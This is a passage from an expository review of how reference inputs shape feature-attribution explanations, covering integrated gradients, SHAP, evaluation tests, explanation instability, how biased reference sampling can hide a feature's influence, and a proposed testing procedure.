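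Early methods such as CF-GNNExplainer only deleted edges. Deletion works when the prediction depends on something the graph contains, but deleting bonds can't add an NO₂ group to a harmless molecule. *Beyond Edge Deletion* (2026) introduces XPlore, which can also add edges and change node features. On a set of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, XPlore changed the prediction for 68% of the graphs, compared with 10% for CF-GNNExplainer. It had the highest or joint highest success rate on 17 of 18 datasets and reached 100% on 10.

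Edited graphs can be unrealistic even when the success rate is high. For example, an added edge may give a carbon atom five bonds. Chemistry software can reject such molecules, but social networks and many other kinds of graph have no comparable rules to check. Even a valid generated molecule has only the model's prediction, whereas both molecules in an activity cliff have a measured potency.

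## How can a choice of reference be tested?

A pairwise explanation can fail in two ways. The attributions may misrepresent how the model treats the two inputs, or they may be accurate for a pair that doesn't answer the user's question. Suppose a homeowner asks why a house got a lower valuation than the one next door, and the software compares it with a house across town. The attributions may all be correct, but they don't explain the difference the homeowner asked about. Most existing tests check only whether the attributions are accurate for the chosen pair.

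### Is any reference acceptable?

Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, argue that a developer can choose any reference, provided everyone reads the result as an explanation of the difference between the input and the reference. They reject Sundararajan and colleagues' advice to look for a reference with a prediction near zero. An object detector, which draws boxes around objects and labels them, still outputs boxes and class scores for a black image, and it is nearly impossible to find an image that sets all its outputs to zero. So they choose the reference first and accept whatever the model predicts for it.

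*The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) shows how a choice of reference can go wrong when people don't know what the reference represents. Kindermans and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They then built a second network for the same digits with 1 subtracted from every pixel, and adjusted its first layer to cancel the shift. Both networks make the same prediction for every digit, but integrated gradients gave them different attributions with a reference of zeros, which is black for the first network and white for the second.

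An example with one pixel shows why. Suppose the first network encodes black as 0 and white as 1, and returns twice the pixel's value, so its output is 2 for white and 0 for black. Against a reference of zero, which is black in this encoding, a white pixel gets an attribution of 2 and a black pixel gets 0. The second network encodes black as −1 and white as 0, so the same reference is now white. A white pixel therefore gets 0 and a black pixel gets −2.

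Using a black image as the reference for both networks removed the discrepancy. But when Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard pattern to every image and again adjusted the network to cancel it, the pattern appeared in the attributions for every reference they tried with integrated gradients. Using a real image $r$ as the reference avoids this problem if it goes through the same processing as the explained image $x$, because the added pattern $m$ cancels out: $(x + m) - (r + m) = x - r$.

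In Cui and Fan's view, both original explanations were correct, one against a black reference and the other against a white one. That defence works only if the reader knows which colour zero stood for. Similarly, Sarpong and Commey count dependence on the reference as a failure only if researchers don't state their reference, or if they present the attributions as the only correct ones.

Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) set a stricter requirement in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (XAI is short for "explainable AI"). They argue that a neutral reference has to lie on the model's decision boundary, where the model scores the classes equally. They propose an algorithm, tested on synthetic data, that samples points on the boundary and picks one for each explained input. They also warn against references far from the data, because the distance to such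 a reference dominates the result of integrated gradients, and inputs from different classes can get nearly the same attributions.

The warning about distance also applies to real references, but the boundary rule seems too narrow for pairwise attribution. Comparing an input with a point on the boundary explains why the model chose a class rather than remaining undecided, while a user may want to know why it chose one class rather than another. Neutrality isn't enough to choose a reference either, since Morasso and colleagues acknowledge that references that are equally neutral for a network can give very different attributions.

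### One prediction, several questions

A 2023 climate study clearly shows how the choice of reference determines which question an explanation answers. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes the study, in which a network estimated the global mean temperature from a map of yearly temperatures. Mamalakis and others, who ran the study, explained the network's estimates relative to three references.

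| Reference | Question it answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros everywhere | Why 15.4°C rather than 0°C? | Large attributions across the tropics and subtropics |
| Average of 1850–1880 | Why was 2022 warmer than the pre-industrial period? | Large attributions on land and in mid-latitude oceans |
| The year 2025 | Why was 2022 cooler than 2025 by 0.3°C? | Small attributions, with no emphasis on El Niño |

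Higgs and colleagues ran a similar comparison on the Lorenz-63 system, three equations from 1963 that describe a simplified form of convection. The system's state is three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$, and its path over time traces two lobes. They trained a network to forecast the state a short time ahead, and its forecasts were almost perfect.

When the reference was the average state, $y$ had the largest attributions overall, and the two lobes looked roughly alike. When the reference was an extreme state at the edge of the left lobe, the attributions were close to zero for nearby states and grew towards the right lobe. Higgs and colleagues say that "neither picture is wrong", but warn that a variable may look important simply because its value is far from the reference.

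They also tried real states close to each explained state, the nearest equivalent to a similar reference. This version used Shapley values instead of integrated gradients, but the two methods gave similar answers when both used the average state. With these close references, the attributions of $x$ and $y$ were highest where the paths split between the two lobes. The plain gradient, which measures the effect of a tiny change, gave a similar pattern. So a very close reference mostly shows which small, realistic changes would affect the forecast, and may not explain much about why the forecast is unusual. Someone who asks why a storm is forecast to be severe may need a more distant reference.

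### Checking the numbers for one pair

The simplest and most common check is whether the attributions add up to $f(x) - f(r)$. Cui and Fan call any discrepancy the attribution error and want it to replace tests that alter the input. But the check doesn't show whether the method divided the total sensibly. In the first worked example, the correct attributions of 6 and 10 add up to 16, but so do 16 and 0. Sarpong and Commey point out that a method designed to give the right total passes automatically. Such a method also passes with any reference, so the check doesn't help in choosing one.

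Another check is to randomise the model's weights, as Shih and colleagues did for generated references. Sarpong and Commey also describe a version that trains the model on shuffled labels, and they consider both checks necessary but not sufficient.

Tests are more informative when researchers build in a known answer. Sarpong and Commey describe one such test for text classifiers, by Bastings and others. Bastings and others add a shortcut to the training data, such as a word that reveals the label, confirm that the trained model uses it, and check whether an attribution method ranks the shortcut near the top. The composite images used to test GANMEX also had a known answer.

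Unlike the check on the total, this test could compare rules for choosing references. A developer could run it with each rule and count how often the planted word ranks first in attribution. If the word is in both the input and the reference, it is a matched feature and gets no attribution, however heavily the model relies on it, so a rule that often returns references containing the word would do badly. The result would apply only to shortcuts like the planted one, but it would reveal rules that hide a known fault.

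For the Lorenz-63 system, Higgs and colleagues could go further because they knew the true equations. They applied the formulas of several attribution methods to the equations and compared the results with the network's attributions. For most methods, the sizes of the two sets of attributions had a correlation of 0.86 to 0.99 when both were calculated with the same formula, but only 0.19 to 0.33 when the formulas differed. Even with known equations, a fair test has to use the same definition of attribution for the equations and the network. Agreement was also weakest where the network forecast best, so accurate predictions don't guarantee that a model has learned the right relationships.

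### Why deletion and insertion tests can't choose the reference

The replacement values in a deletion or insertion test act as a second reference, and they can determine which attributions look best. For example, the model $f(a,b) = a + 3b$ predicts 9 for the explained input (6, 1). The table shows how the prediction falls with two sets of replacement values.

| Replacement values | Replacing $a$ first | Replacing $b$ first | Better order |
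|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 9 → 3 → 0 | 9 → 6 → 0 | $a$ first |
| (5, −1) | 9 → 8 → 2 | 9 → 3 → 2 | $b$ first |

With (0, 0) as the reference, the attributions are 6 for $a$ and 3 for $b$. With (5, −1), they are 1 and 6. Each reference therefore gives the ranking that does best when the test replaces features with that reference's values. This always holds for linear models and probably tends to hold for others, although Hama and colleagues' example of overlapping effects shows that it isn't exact. Each reference thus tends to do well when tested with its own values, while testing them all with the same values favours references that resemble those values. This may have helped the mask token in Enguehard's experiments, and Contrast-CAT even used a deletion test to select the attributions it reported.

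*Back to the Baseline* contains a more general proof for linear models with weights $w_i$. If the deletion test replaces features with zeros, the best order for deleting them is by $w_i x_i$, the weight times the feature's value. Integrated gradients with a zero reference, RISE, and occlusion (which hides one part of the input at a time) all give this order. If the test adds random noise instead, the best order depends only on $w_i$, which favours the plain gradient.

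The result holds as stated if the noise lowers the values on average. But the proof uses noise between 0 and 1, which raises the prediction wherever the weight is positive, so the lowest weights should come first. In either case, the test with noise does not depend on the values of the explained input, unlike the test with zeros.

The same problem appears with real networks. The researchers compared more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, using a standard image classifier. They tried 11 ways to fill in missing pixels, including constant colours, noise, shuffled pixels and local averages. The methods' ranking on the deletion test changed greatly depending on which filling was used, so a developer could make a favourite method look good by choosing a filling that suits it. Results for a second type of network, a vision transformer, were just as unstable.

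Insertion rankings were steadier for the first network, but the insertion test may mainly reward methods that quickly bring the image back close to the training data. The image starts out as nothing but filling, and on average the methods earned 80% of their insertion score while it was still off-distribution, as measured by its distance from the nearest training image in the classifier's embedding. With deletion, most of the score came from images that were still close to the data. Other researchers had proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score as a more stable measure, but those rankings also changed with the filling.

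A good filling should remove information without taking the image off-distribution. None of the existing fillings did both, and those that removed more information also took the images further from the data. Filling the gaps with a generative model doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. Whether the test removes the snow or the dog, the generator fills the gap with snow, so the evidence the classifier uses never disappears.

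The paper's own solution is to compute an image $r$ for which the classifier's last layer before the output is as close to zero as possible:

$$\min_r \lVert h(r) \rVert^2$$

The search keeps the mix of coarse and fine detail found in an average photograph. The resulting image balanced the two requirements better than the other fillings did, but every network needs its own image.

This image is meant to be the same for every photograph and to contain nothing the network recognises. A similar reference for pairwise attribution should instead share most of the explained image's content. It still has to stay on-distribution, but it doesn't have to remove information. A similar photograph may still show a dog, which is acceptable because the user didn't ask why the model saw a dog rather than nothing.

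Cui and Fan also object that a deletion test removes features in only one order, which matters when features work only together. A child needs two parents, so removing either one removes the child, and the test gives all the credit to whichever parent it removes first. The Shapley value averages over both orders and gives each parent half.

ROAR retrains the model on inputs with the top-ranked features removed, so the model isn't tested on unfamiliar inputs. Sarpong and Commey consider it one of the more defensible tests, but each measurement takes a complete training run. ROAR also evaluates an attribution method over a whole dataset, so it can't show whether one particular pair was a good choice.

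### How often do equally good references disagree?

If several references fit the question equally well, we can at least check whether they lead to the same explanation. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check on SHAP, the family of Shapley approximations that includes KernelSHAP. They kept the model and the explained input fixed and ran the explanation five times, each with a different random background of 100 records. The table shows how often two runs disagreed for one type of neural network.

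| Dataset | Test cases | Top feature differs | Set of top three features differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 198 | 4.4% | 28% |
| Diabetes | 79 | 5.9% | 30% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 42.9% | 49% |

In one case, the model was 94% confident that an applicant was a bad risk, yet two of the runs shared none of their top three features. Someone given the first explanation would try to change different things from someone given the second. Confident predictions generally had more stable explanations than uncertain ones, but on Give Me Some Credit the opposite was true for several types of model.

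KernelSHAP can sample which sets of features to evaluate, so the background isn't the only source of randomness. Hwang and colleagues don't claim to separate the two sources completely, but some of their results help to distinguish them. The diabetes data have only eight features, so KernelSHAP evaluated all 256 sets. Disagreement fell to almost zero when the background contained all 313 training records, so sampling the background probably caused nearly all the disagreement on these data. German credit has 16 features, and KernelSHAP evaluated at most 1,024 of the 65,536 sets. With every training record in the background, the top three features still differed in about 9% to 13% of comparisons for the two neural networks, so the sampling of feature sets must matter there.

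On Give Me Some Credit, increasing the background from 100 to 1,600 records reduced disagreement about the top three from 49% to 19%.

These disagreements are often small. When Hwang and colleagues measured the distance between two sets of attributions instead of comparing their rankings, almost none of the differences looked large. If two features have attributions of 0.050 and 0.048, a tiny change reverses their order. Rankings alone exaggerate the disagreement in such cases, but a distance alone can hide a change in the top feature.

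Stability can also be misleading. Replacing the random background with 100 cluster centres that summarise the training data made the runs agree much more closely. But on Give Me Some Credit, their top three features differed from those obtained with the full training data in 78% to 90% of cases, depending on the model. In the extreme case of a single fixed reference, exact Shapley values are identical every time, but the next-best reference might still give a different result.

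None of these experiments used a single similar record as the reference. Attributions against one random reference would vary about ten times (the square root of 100) as much as averages over 100. Similar references should vary less than random ones, but how much less is unclear. For the birds in Goyal and colleagues' study, the most important cell usually stayed the same across references from one species, which is mildly encouraging.

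Hwang and colleagues suggest reporting the spread over several runs instead of a single result. For the applicant mentioned above, part of their report looks like this:

| Feature | Median attribution | Range | Range of ranks | Runs in which it was in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1–4 | 3 of 5 |
| Amount of credit | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1–6 | 3 of 5 |
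| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3–11 | 3 of 5 |
| Existing loans | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2–11 | 1 of 5 |

They count a feature in the "stable core" if it is in the top three in at least four of the five runs. This applicant's explanation has no features in its stable core, while the median applicant's has three. The same format would work for five similar references instead of five random backgrounds.

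### Choosing references to hide a feature

Someone who controls the references can hide a feature's influence without changing the model, and this is easy with a single reference. A lender whose model penalises older applicants can choose a reference of the same age as the applicant, as in Sundararajan and Najmi's loan example. The resulting explanation is a fair account of what the applicant could change, but it is misleading about whether their age counted against them.

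The manipulation is harder to see when there are many references. The attribution is an average over the background records, so it changes with the mix of records. In an earlier example, feature $a$ received 7 against the reference (1, 1) and −7 against (5, 1). Suppose 80% of the records in a large dataset are like the first and 20% are like the second. A random sample gives $a$ an attribution of about 0.8 × 7 − 0.2 × 7 = 4.2. A sample with equal numbers of both gives it zero, even though every record in it is real. Hwang and colleagues cite a 2023 paper on this kind of attack, *Fooling SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, by Laberge and others.

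An auditor can compare the sample with the full dataset. A random sample of 100 would contain about 20 records like (5, 1), with a standard deviation of 4, so 50 would be an obvious sign of tampering. But 28 would be only two standard deviations above the average, which can happen by chance, and it would lower the attribution to 3.1, about a quarter below its value without tampering. With a sample of 10,000, an excess of two standard deviations would lower it only to 4.1. Requiring a larger background sample therefore limits how far someone can shift the attribution without being detected.

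Comparing one feature at a time isn't enough. The two backgrounds below contain the same values of $a$ and the same values of $b$ but pair them differently. The model is again $2a + 3b + ab$, and the explained input is (3, 2).

| Background | Average attribution of $a$ | Average prediction for the background |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (5, 4) | −2 | 22 |
| (1, 4) and (5, 0) | 2 | 14 |

A mixture with equal numbers of all four records gives $a$ an attribution of zero. Checking each feature separately would find nothing wrong with any of these backgrounds, but their average predictions differ. An auditor should therefore also compare the predictions and the combinations of features.

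It is safer if the party with an interest in the result does not choose the reference. The auditor can draw the background, or the developer can use every record if the dataset is small enough. For a single reference, the developer can publish the selection rule before computing any attributions, so that anyone with the data can repeat the search and get the same record. Otherwise, the developer could try several similarity measures and keep the one with the most convenient result. For a sensitive feature such as age, the auditor should also ask for at least one reference in which that feature differs.

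Kindermans and colleagues showed that attributions can also be manipulated by changing the encoding instead of the references. They chose a drawing of a cat as the target attribution, then worked out what constant pattern to add to every image to produce it. Publishing the reference wouldn't expose this manipulation unless the developer also published how the software prepares its inputs.

### A procedure for testing a reference

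Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions. It is based on five choices that can change the result: the value function, the reference, the path from the reference to the input, the distribution of altered inputs, and the rule for passing credit back through a network. A pairwise Shapley explanation depends mainly on the value function and the reference. Integrated gradients also needs a path, and the remaining two choices matter for other families of methods. For images, text and graphs, a developer should also report the correspondence and the grouping of features.

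Together with the results above, this suggests the following procedure for a developer who wants to use a similar reference.

1. **State the question.** Write it as "Why P rather than Q?" and decide which outcome Q the reference must have and which features must match. Choose the similarity measure at the same time, before computing any attributions.

2. **Show the reference and its distance.** The user should see both inputs and both predictions. A distance of 0.31 means little by itself, so give it a scale: for example, 90% of the inputs in a test set may have a reference closer than that. The user can then object that the pair doesn't fit the question, which no automatic test can establish.

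3. **Repeat the explanation with several near neighbours.** Five references that satisfy the same conditions are enough for a report like the one above, although Albini and colleagues needed 10 or more when they averaged over neighbours. Define the features on the explained input, such as regions of its photograph, because a word that occurs in only one of the references can't have a rank in the others. Report the sizes of the attributions along with the ranks. If the references disagree, they may be answering different questions, and grouping them as Merrick and Taly did is better than averaging the disagreement away.

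4. **Check the hybrids.** Take a few hundred of the hybrid inputs and measure how far each is from its nearest training example in the model's embedding, as in *Back to the Baseline*. Do the same for ordinary test inputs. If most hybrids are further away than 95% of the test inputs, the attributions largely describe how the model behaves on unfamiliar data. Larger groups of features or a different reference may help. Passing this check doesn't prove that the hybrids are realistic.

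5. **Decline to explain if no reference is close enough.** A nearest neighbour always exists, even for an input unlike anything in the collection, so the software needs a limit. There is no established value for it. One way to set it is to run the third and fourth steps on a test set and find the distance beyond which the neighbours usually disagree or the hybrids usually fail. Beyond that limit, the developer can generate a reference and label it as artificial, or tell the user that the collection contains no suitable comparison.

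The steps come from separate studies, most of which used tables or null baselines, and the procedure as a whole is untested. It requires modest compute for single references. Five references need five times as many model runs as one, but a twentieth as many as a background of 100 records.
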